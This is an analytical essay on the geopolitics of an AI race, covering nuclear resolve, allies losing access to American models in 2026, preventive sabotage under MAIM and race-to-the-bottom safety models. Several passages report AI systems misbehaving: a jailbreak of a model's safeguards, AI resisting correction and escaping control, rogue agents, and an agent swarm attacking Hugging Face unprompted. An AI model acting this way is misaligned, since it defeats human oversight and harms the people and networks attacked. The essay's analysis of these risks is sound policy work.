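Coercion means using threats or harm to make another state do something it would rather not do. Between states without nuclear weapons, the stronger one usually has the advantage, because both can guess who would win a war. But Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a dispute between two nuclear states depends less on the balance of power, such as which has more weapons or a larger economy, than on what he calls the "balance of nerves". Strategists also call this the balance of resolve, Jervis's idea that the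 side which cares more and will risk more tends to prevail.

His example is the United States and Russia. The American economy is about 15 times as large, and American conventional forces are far superior. But on issues that matter enough to Russia, such as its territory or the survival of its regime, Russia can take steps that make a nuclear war or accident more likely. The United States has less at stake and so less reason to accept that risk, which limits what it can demand.

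A hypothetical example shows how the richer state can end up backing down. Suppose both governments count a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. The United States wants a concession worth 5 to it, and refusing is worth 200 to Russia. The United States should accept a risk of nuclear war of at most 0.5 per cent (5 ÷ 1,000), and Russia up to 20 per cent (200 ÷ 1,000). Doubling the size of the American economy would not change either limit.

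An AI lead would make the leader willing to accept a higher risk of nuclear war if it reduced what the leader expected to lose in one. If better missile defences cut the American loss to 100, the United States would accept a risk of 5 per cent, still well below the 20 per cent Russia would accept. The American loss would have to fall below 25 before the United States would accept a higher risk than Russia. So a lead that left most of Russia's deterrent intact would gain the United States little on the issues Russia cares about most.

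Real governments can't measure resolve like this, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own. There have also been too few crises to tell whether leaders behave as the theory predicts. And the weaker side isn't always the more determined one. If the United States fell behind China in AI and the two were in a dispute over Taiwan, China might well be both stronger and more determined.

### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

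Winter-Levy accepts that coercion and intense competition continue under nuclear deterrence, and a state can suffer badly from both. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and sent Ukraine weapons that have killed many Russian soldiers. Russia's nuclear arsenal probably helped keep NATO troops out of the war, but it did not prevent the freeze or the weapons shipments. China's arsenal has not stopped the United States from restricting China's supply of advanced chips.

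A state with much better AI could apply more of this kind of pressure. It might read a rival's diplomatic messages during a trade negotiation, shut down a port for a day, or deny the rival's companies the AI models their competitors use. Strategists call this *salami tactics*, because the stronger state takes one slice at a time. No single action is worth a nuclear war, so a threat to start one in response is hard to believe. Over ten years, though, the combined losses could exceed those from a lost border war.

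The trailing state can also put pressure on the leader, which still needs minerals, machines and customers despite its lead in AI. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and motors, and the two governments agreed on a truce.

### How America's allies lost access in 2026

America's allies already trail it in AI, and in 2026 their access to an American model became a diplomatic matter. In April Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, for cyber defence under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic refused it to EU regulators, while three Japanese banks reportedly got it after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. OpenAI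 said it would give the EU its own latest model.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards released to the public a few days earlier. The company switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it had no other way to be sure of complying. The company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It said that the software flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

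Australia's security agencies lost access to Mythos only two weeks after receiving it, according to Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic’s most advanced AI*. NATO and several European governments also lost access without notice. The Next Web (2026) reported that Downing Street asked for a British exemption and the White House replied that there was "zero chance". The Commerce Department's order treated Britain and France the same as Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, so the British and French arsenals did not protect their access.

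In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that others can switch off, and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon talked about "a digital colony of the U.S." IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, which quotes both men, rejects the idea that Washington had used a kill switch on Europe and treats the affair as a security problem that needed better governance. But it also criticises the order for sorting people by nationality instead of by threat, which did nothing about American cybercriminals.

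In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether Britain's growing dependence on American companies in health, education and security was a critical weakness. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not directly address the security question, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. She said Britain wanted to build "technologies that no one else can do without".

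Washington restored access in stages. A few American cybersecurity firms got Mythos 5 back first, followed by approved US government bodies and Glasswing members on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day (German Marshall Fund, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again (Ya Libnan, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was choosing which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

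Britain had another scare in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations. The AI Security Institute, which usually tests models before their release, was not among them. It did get early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a government spokesperson cited in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, so Britain had not lost access to every frontier model. The Financial Times had already reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent study of what losing access would mean, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

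In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long this would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The American rules were still unpublished then. Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) noted that it was unclear whether the rules stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

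The practical harm is hard to judge. An ally that lost access to Mythos could switch to an OpenAI model or download an open Chinese one that was a few months behind. But Washington could cut off access to the OpenAI model too, and few allied governments would want to defend their networks with Chinese AI.

Britain has depended on the United States for decades for its Trident nuclear missiles, which are more important than access to an AI model. It draws them from a stock shared with the US Navy. If Washington ended that arrangement, the missiles already aboard British submarines would still work for some time, whereas a country using a model hosted in an American data centre could lose access within hours.

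### What trailing states can bargain with

France is better placed than most because it has Mistral, the EU's main developer of frontier models. In early December President Emmanuel Macron gathered Mistral, BMW, the Dutch company ASML and others to plan more European computing power and chip development. He set no budget or timetable, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China*.

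In *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, Dada recommends that Europe try to build its own frontier models but assume it may fail. Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States more than 75 per cent. She wants to raise Europe's share to 20 per cent within five years, partly by inviting American companies to build data centres there in return for guaranteed access to their models. She also wants a coalition of middle powers that each control part of the supply chain. Chipmakers need ASML's machines, South Korea's memory chips and Japan's manufacturing equipment. She expects any one of these to provide little leverage by itself, because new technology could make it unnecessary.

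States without nuclear weapons are the most exposed to a hostile AI leader, since they have no deterrent of their own to limit its demands. Many of them rely on the United States for both AI and nuclear protection, so they can't easily threaten to turn to another country. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, even though the US government was withholding the best American models from them.

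Countries outside the main rivalry can lose too. On 16 November the United States finalised a rule requiring more licences for exports of AI technology to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. American officials feared that others would use data centres in those countries to get round existing controls.

### Whether a lead would last for decades

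In 1853 an American squadron that included two steam warships sailed into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had nothing to match them and gave way the next year without a war. Later treaties limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. Japan had lost part of its independence largely because it had fallen behind in technology, and it didn't regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. But it caught up, and by 1905 it had defeated Russia with mostly imported ships and methods.

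Britain industrialised first and had the world's strongest navy throughout the nineteenth century, so a technological lead can support military power for a long time. Its economic lead ended sooner. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from about 23 per cent in 1880 to under 14 per cent in 1913, while the American share more than doubled to 32 per cent.

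The Soviet Union shows that nuclear weapons do little to prevent slow decline. It fell far behind the West in computing, and in 1991 it broke up without being invaded, while it still had tens of thousands of warheads. Historians disagree about how much its technological lag contributed to the breakup.

A state that falls behind in AI could also fall behind economically if AI raised growth in a rival country but not at home. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 3. After 30 years the second is about a third larger. If AI raised the second economy's growth to 5 per cent, it would be about 2.4 times as large as the first after the same period, and could afford far more ships, missiles and chips.

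For that to happen, the follower would have to go decades without copying the AI or using it well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, citing work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies. They also expect theft, and report that most people place AI companies at 2 or 3 on a cybersecurity scale from 1 to 5, where level 5 means being able to stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state.

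A lead in models alone therefore seems unlikely to last for decades. A country might stay ahead much longer if it used a brief lead to build more factories and power stations and train more engineers, because these are slower to copy than models. A lead in models could also last if recursive self-improvement kept accelerating, but there is no historical case to test this against.

### How the winner could lose control

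The leading state benefits from its AI only while it can control the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race makes losing control more likely. If an AI system pursued its own goals and resisted correction, the state that built it first would have no decisive advantage and might be the first victim.

Part of their argument is that a race leaves researchers less time to learn to control AI. Researchers learn this partly by studying existing models, so if a race doubles the pace of development, they have half as long to study each model before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour help only if the developer can stop when a model fails, and a government that equates second place with defeat will find it hard to stop. Recursive self-improvement, which is supposed to put the leader out of reach, would make this worse.

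Even if AI reliably obeyed its users, a small group could use it to seize power. Officials and companies could also hand decisions over to AI, one at a time, until people lost control of their institutions.

The usual reply is that a rival's AI might be less safe. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who wrote in September that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". If Amodei is right, coming second would not protect the United States, because an AI system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could attack American networks too. A careful country that was ahead could also give up some of its lead to work on safety.

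That reply assumes the leader is more careful. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of national strength irrelevant. American companies' record in 2026 is not reassuring, since both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by their AI agents. Chinese developers may have had similar problems and not disclosed them.

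Whether a government should race anyway depends partly on how it compares the two disasters. Suppose that racing cuts the chance of domination by a rival from 40 per cent to 20 per cent, but raises the chance of losing control of AI from 5 per cent to 15 per cent. Racing then makes sense only if losing control would be less than twice as bad as domination. On those numbers, a government would race if it expected loss of control to mean a serious but recoverable accident, but not if it expected human extinction.

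## Whether the trailing state would attack first

A state that expects to be at its rival's mercy in five years may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. Such an attack is *preventive*, meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger. A *pre-emptive* attack is meant to strike first when the rival is about to attack.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, considers preventive attack the path to war most closely tied to an AI race. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he uses the term to cover cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers as well as missile strikes on data centres. He adds that the leader might attack too, to keep a monopoly it had just won.

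### When attacking looks better than waiting

A state has a reason to attack if

chance that the rival will dominate it × chance that an attack would prevent this × harm of being dominated > expected cost of attacking

Suppose a government scores the harm of being dominated by its rival at 100. It puts the chance of domination at 50 per cent if it doesn't attack, and the chance that an attack would prevent domination at 60 per cent. The expected benefit of attacking is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30. If the expected harm from attacking, including the risk of retaliation, is 20, the government should attack. If new intelligence lowers the chance of domination to 30 per cent, the expected benefit falls to 18 and the government should hold back. The benefit and harm are equal when the chance of domination is one in three.

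Nuclear weapons increase the expected harm of attacking. If nuclear war would be five times as bad as domination, it scores 500, so a 20 per cent risk of it adds 100 to the expected harm. An attack carrying that risk would not be worthwhile even if the government were certain that its rival would otherwise dominate it. If the chance of domination is the original 50 per cent, the government should accept no more than a 6 per cent risk of nuclear war.

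Doubt also gives the government a reason to wait for better information, as long as an attack would still work later. In the first example, attacking at once brings a certain loss of 20 and still leaves a 20 per cent chance of domination, for an expected loss of 40. If the government could instead wait a year, find out for certain whether the rival was going to succeed, and attack only if it was, the expected loss would be 30. But if the rival spent that year protecting its data centres, so that a later attack had only a 30 per cent chance of working, the expected loss from waiting would rise to 45, and attacking at once would be better. The rival's defences can therefore provoke the attack they are meant to prevent, if the trailing state sees the work before it is finished.

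The leading state could try to lower the other side's fears by promising not to exploit its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable. That would be hard if adversaries were very confident that Washington would both gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. The paper considers it more realistic that they would be unsure, in which case a little reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. In the example, if the trailing government saw only an even chance that the leading state would abuse its position, the left side would fall from 30 to 15, and the government would not attack.

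Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is more doubtful in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The United States might instruct its AI models never to help overthrow a foreign government. But Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind a state once it had escaped the pressures that normally make states keep their word.

### Why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union

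Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many atomic bombs. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later, Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and President Harry Truman publicly rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators.

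The idea also had supporters outside the armed forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes, although historians dispute whether he wanted a war or only an ultimatum backed by the threat of war.

American officials knew their nuclear advantage was shrinking. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to do the United States serious damage. It still advised against attacking first. It said an atomic attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army could respond by overrunning most of Europe and Asia. It also predicted that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wondered, in a note to his secretary of state, whether duty to future generations might one day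 require starting a war at the best moment. By early 1955 his administration's written policy ruled out starting such a war.

In terms of the inequality, an attack was unlikely to solve the problem and certain to bring heavy losses. American leaders also thought they could live with a Soviet bomb because they expected to deter its use, so the harm they foresaw from waiting was much less than total. A Chinese or American leader who believed the strong claim about AI would expect waiting to do far more harm.

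Another difference is that the United States was far ahead in 1950 and would have been attacking to stay ahead. A state attacking because it had fallen behind in AI would be more like Japan in 1941, an example Mueller uses. The United States had cut off Japan's oil and was building a much larger navy, so Japanese leaders expected their position to keep getting worse. They attacked a country they knew to be stronger and lost what they had hoped to protect.

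Governments have attacked nuclear programmes since then. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, whose advertisement two months earlier had urged Trump to win the AI war. The three now argued that a state that tried to win outright should expect sabotage from its rivals. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

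Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states have reason to stop a rival that is close to building superintelligence, because the rival would either lose control of it and endanger everyone or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. They therefore think an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission recommended in 2024, is a bad idea. They argue that China could watch the site by satellite and would not wait for the project to finish before responding.

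They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. **Spying.** Intelligence agencies read developers' messages and learn what they are training.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders corrupt the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable at the best of times, so the developer may not realise that anyone has interfered.
3. **Open cyberattack.** The attacker shuts down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
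4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre or its power supply.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker strikes many data centres, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper argues that this threat already exists, because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is hard. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

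They also want governments to make the threat more stable. Each side should explain in advance which actions it would take and when, so that the other does not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. States should get better at cyberattacks so that they never need to use missiles. They should build data centres far from cities in case they do. They should also leave their largest data centres unprotected, much as the 1972 treaty left cities open to missiles. Inspections would help states tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that only runs a chatbot. Chip controls would keep terrorists and reckless governments out of the competition.

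### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name MAIM is modeled on *mutual assured destruction*, or MAD, the Cold War term for deterrence under mutual vulnerability. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect MAIM to exist alongside MAD, so a state would face both threats at once.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the threatened act | A nuclear attack | An AI project that a rival regards as a bid for dominance |
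| How visible the trigger is | Satellites and radars detect a large launch within minutes | Spies or inspectors have to find out what a data centre is training |
| What the threatened act achieves | It kills millions of people and wrecks the economy | It delays the project, probably by months or a few years |
| Whether the target can retaliate | It has already fired, and more strikes won't save its cities | It still has its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons |

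A state that carries out the nuclear threat has already suffered a nuclear attack, whereas one that carries out the MAIM threat has to start the hostilities while its own cities are intact. This makes a threat to fire missiles at data centres harder to believe than the nuclear one. Threats of cyber sabotage are easier to believe, because states already hack one another in peacetime.

A government that trusts its submarines to survive a first strike can wait to find out whether an alarm is real and still retaliate if it is. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may find that its rival's AI project has succeeded and that sabotage no longer works, so it has to act on weaker evidence than a nuclear commander would want.

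Retaliation in kind would do little to deter the trailing state, because the leader would lose more if each side wrecked the other's data centres. Mueller compares the exchange to giving up a rook to take a queen in chess. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and the trailing state might then doubt that the leader would follow through.

Covert sabotage can't deter a developer that doesn't know about it. Conversely, if a training run failed because of an ordinary bug, a nervous government might blame its rival and hit back.

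### The critics and the replies

Delaney tests MAIM by breaking it into three claims, with China as the trailing state. The first is that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. The second is that China would then act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first claim a 70 per cent chance, the second 60 per cent if the first holds, and the third 60 per cent if both hold, which makes about 25 per cent for all three. He also collects the main objections and replies, some from a response by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja.

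#### Unclear red lines

No point in AI progress is an obvious trigger for an attack. Partly for this reason, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND analyst, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. A leader could exploit this by making each training run only slightly larger than the last. Recursive self-improvement doesn't provide a clear threshold either, because it comes in degrees. Anthropic's AI was already leading about a quarter of the company's research by August, and no attack followed.

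One reply is that vague threats can work. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably take more liberties if it knew that no NATO country ever would. Another is that China could show where its limits were by starting with small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. Both replies assume that the leading state interprets the signals correctly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if the important people on each side already believe in it. A government that had never taken superintelligence seriously would not understand why its data centres were under attack.

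#### Dispersed and hidden computing

The same RAND analyst thinks the basic threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Developers might also spread a training run across many sites or move it underground.

Defenders of MAIM answer that computing power is still concentrated in a few places, and that moving or protecting it would take years, which the trailing state could use to catch up. Both sides could be right, because they have different tasks in mind. A state might interrupt one frontier training run by hitting a few very large sites, but it would have to hit far more to stop an industry from resuming the work elsewhere.

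China could also claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model. Even if this were a bluff, American generals might hesitate to trust the model with anything important.

#### Progress that sabotage can't reach

Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy the researchers' ideas that produce better algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to slow AI progress for a while but not stop it. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to surpass today's best AI systems without a giant data centre, so an attacker will have fewer targets.

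Hendrycks and his co-authors accept part of this. They hope states will use the standoff to agree on ways of checking one another's projects, and don't want it to last for decades. A delay could also help a great deal if a country was only slightly behind. If China is a few months behind, a six-month delay might be enough for it to catch up. But China would have to repeat the sabotage whenever the gap reopened, and the Americans would learn from each attack.

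#### Escalation to nuclear war

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attacks as a last resort that will probably be unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that they will remain unnecessary. A leading AI project could use its own models to find and fix the flaws that hackers rely on, and to watch its staff more closely. If spying and hacking stopped working, a rival would have only missiles left. It might also fire them at the wrong building after misjudging where the most advanced model was being trained.

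Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want AI companies to stay below the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see inside them and sabotage a project without bombing it. Hendrycks and his co-authors likewise recommend security that would keep out terrorists but not a superpower, and they consider keeping out a superpower impractical anyway. This would be an unusual policy for a government to defend in public, and it would make models easier to steal.

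Some of the critics' alternatives are dangerous too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or an unrestrained race is more likely to lead to nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that mutual threats of sabotage would probably be safer than a race, provided each side could see and disrupt what the other was doing, but warns that states could still build AI they couldn't control.

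### Copying the leader or rushing ahead

A trailing state has options other than attacking. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach artificial general intelligence first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack would then be counterproductive, because it would destroy the research Chinese spies hoped to steal. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason for sabotage, since it has little chance of competing.

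*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the possibility of theft to argue against an American race to superintelligence. If China can steal the results, it will keep pace and the United States will gain little from racing. If it can't, it has a stronger reason to attack. China might also hold off because it thinks it can win, but then the race would be very close and both countries would be devoting almost all their resources to it.

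The trailing state might instead release its own AI before it is safe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, published in January 2026, argues that deterrence gives way to this kind of pre-emption when the winner takes everything. In what the article calls the "suicide region", Washington and Beijing would both know that the technology was dangerous, but each would be more afraid of the other getting it first.

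*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players deciding when to deploy an artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy wins the prize, the second gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. Tan finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy first.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each player, and there is a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe whoever goes first. Going first is then worth 50 − 500 = −450, and coming second is worth −500. Both are terrible, but going first is better by 50. If the catastrophe were worth −10,000, the totals would be −4,950 and −5,000, and going first would still be better by 50. The catastrophe cancels out because the player faces the same chance of it either way.

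The result depends mostly on that assumption. If restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely, the size of the disaster matters again. Suppose that when one player holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that the other does too and nothing bad happens. If a catastrophe is worth −1,000, holding back is now worth −400 and going first is worth −450, so holding back is better. If a catastrophe is worth only −100, holding back is worth −40 and going first is worth 0, so the players would race.

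In a 2025 model that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found that cooperation could be stable if the danger from uncontrolled AI outweighed the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the situation before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, each player has to assume the other is speeding up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think the United States and China have reached that stage, noting that companies in both countries still publish AI models that their rivals can download.

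*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), models the United States and China in a series of games in which sabotage is one of the choices. Cooperation gives the two countries the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", the option of a pre-emptive strike, or repeated play makes the situation less stable, even though repeated play often makes cooperation easier in games of this kind. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only after he includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

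These models show which assumptions lead to sabotage or haste, but not how likely a real government is to choose either. Simulations with AI players don't settle this. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. In every game about a shift in power, they reasoned that they should act before the balance changed. The instructions prompted some of this reasoning. Claude, playing a rising power, cited the scenario's explicit statement that the opportunity might not come again. The language models had also learned from human writing about war, in which this argument is common, and they faced no real losses if war broke out.

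### Why confidence in winning is dangerous

In his essay for AI Prospects, Eric Drexler argues that uncertainty about who is ahead helps to keep the peace. A government doesn't know what its rival's AI can do, how new weapons would perform in a war, or which secrets the rival has stolen. In 2023 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers, in an operation called Volt Typhoon, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years without being noticed. A government this uncertain can't count on winning, which Drexler sees as a reason to cooperate.

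Drexler fears that if the uncertainty cleared and one side became confident of winning, the other might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that it was about to lose everything, and consider using nuclear weapons. One possibility he mentions is a nuclear explosion high above the sea near the enemy's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected electronics for hundreds of kilometres inland, including those in data centres, without directly killing anyone. The attacker would be gambling that its enemy would respond in the same way rather than strike the attacker's cities. Delaney also expects such a pulse to severely damage the power grid, so the attack could still kill many people indirectly.

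Uncertainty can also cause an attack. In the invented example, the government attacks if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above one in three. If doubt lowers its estimate from 50 per cent to 20, it doesn't attack. But if it would have estimated 5 per cent with good information, and secrecy makes it guess 40, it attacks because of the doubt. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, thinks the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence arrives, because governments may misjudge one another. She thinks faster and more open progress could be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, disagrees about speed because he thinks companies and countries that hurry neglect safety and security.

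Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also argue, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that AI is so hard to count that each side could misjudge the balance in its own favor and go to war expecting to win. For example, one side might not know that the other had already hacked its forces.

Mueller thinks deterrence will probably hold against a major attack, since leaders are usually reluctant to take large risks knowingly. He worries more about small, deniable attacks, which are harder to deter and could escalate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, whatever happens in the race. Spare capacity and backups would reduce what an attacker could gain and would threaten China less than new missiles would.

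His least demanding recommendation is that the leading country avoid exaggerating what AI will do for it. Companies make this difficult because bold predictions attract investors, and American officials make it difficult too. Bessent said that nothing else would matter once China pulled away. If Chinese leaders believed the same about America, they would have a reason to act before America pulled away.

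## Whether agreed parity would be safer than a lead

If the fear of being left behind could start a war, the United States and China might do better to agree that neither will pull far ahead. Neither government would then need to fear domination, so neither would have much reason to sabotage the other or to release a system before testing it. Bauschard warns that China might see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which suggested that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan if they believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence.

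Equality could also let both sides slow down. Continuations, an investor's blog, argues on economic grounds that AI companies would all gain if they slowed down together, though any company that slowed down alone would lose ground. Businesses are years away from making full use of existing models, it argues, while the cost of building the next ones keeps rising.

People who prefer a lead think equality makes rivals careless. A country that is a year ahead in frontier models can spend three months on extra tests and still be nine months ahead, whereas a country that is level with its rival falls behind as soon as it pauses. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety measures campaigners ask for would cut America's lead in computing power by 1 or 2 per cent, from about ten to one to about 9.8 to one. The estimate leaves out a long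 pause, which would reduce the lead much more. Anthropic also argues that the countries leading in AI can shape the rules for everyone.

But the companies in the leading country also compete with each other. Anthropic can't safely use America's lead over China to do more testing if OpenAI would overtake Anthropic in the meantime. A national lead therefore improves safety only if those companies agree to wait, or their government makes them.

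### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

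A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 minus its *enmity*, a number from 0 to 1. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than taking risks.

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, each knows the other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The follower would do so, because it prefers an almost 20 per cent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the follower could win only by going below zero. The leader then wins, with a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

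In general, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.9 would be 90 per cent safe even against a bitter enemy, while two equal teams would take no precautions. This strongly supports a lead over a close race, but it doesn't show whether a lead is safer than agreed parity.

The table gives the overall chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, from the formulas in the paper.

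| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is also more dangerous when teams know about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, has more reason to take risks than a team that knows nothing about either.

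This complicates inspections, which would tell each country more about the other. But the United States and China already know roughly what their own AI can do, so only the last two columns are relevant. Sharing that knowledge makes no difference in the first row, lowers the risk in the second and raises it in the fourth. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

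The teams in the model can't make agreements. If two equal teams could, and each promised a safety level of 0.9, the chance of disaster would fall to 10 per cent, but either team could win by secretly dropping to 0.89. If one team were ahead by 0.2, the other would have to drop below 0.7 to win, which inspectors would be much more likely to notice. An agreement between equals therefore needs better inspections than one that preserves a lead. But the trailing team has little reason to sign an agreement that preserves the lead, because it is certain to lose if it complies.

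Later models reach different results because they use different rules. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues model developers who race over many rounds and copy whichever strategy does best. If AI supremacy is achievable soon, developers who ignore safety win and society is worse off. If it is far off, society can sometimes gain from more risk-taking, so a rule that helps in a short race might do harm in a long one. Tan's model of deployment is bleaker than the 2013 model because a player who holds back doesn't reduce the danger at all.

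### Slowing down while staying ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei tried to combine a slower pace of AI development with an American lead. He wanted to slow down because AI was speeding up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

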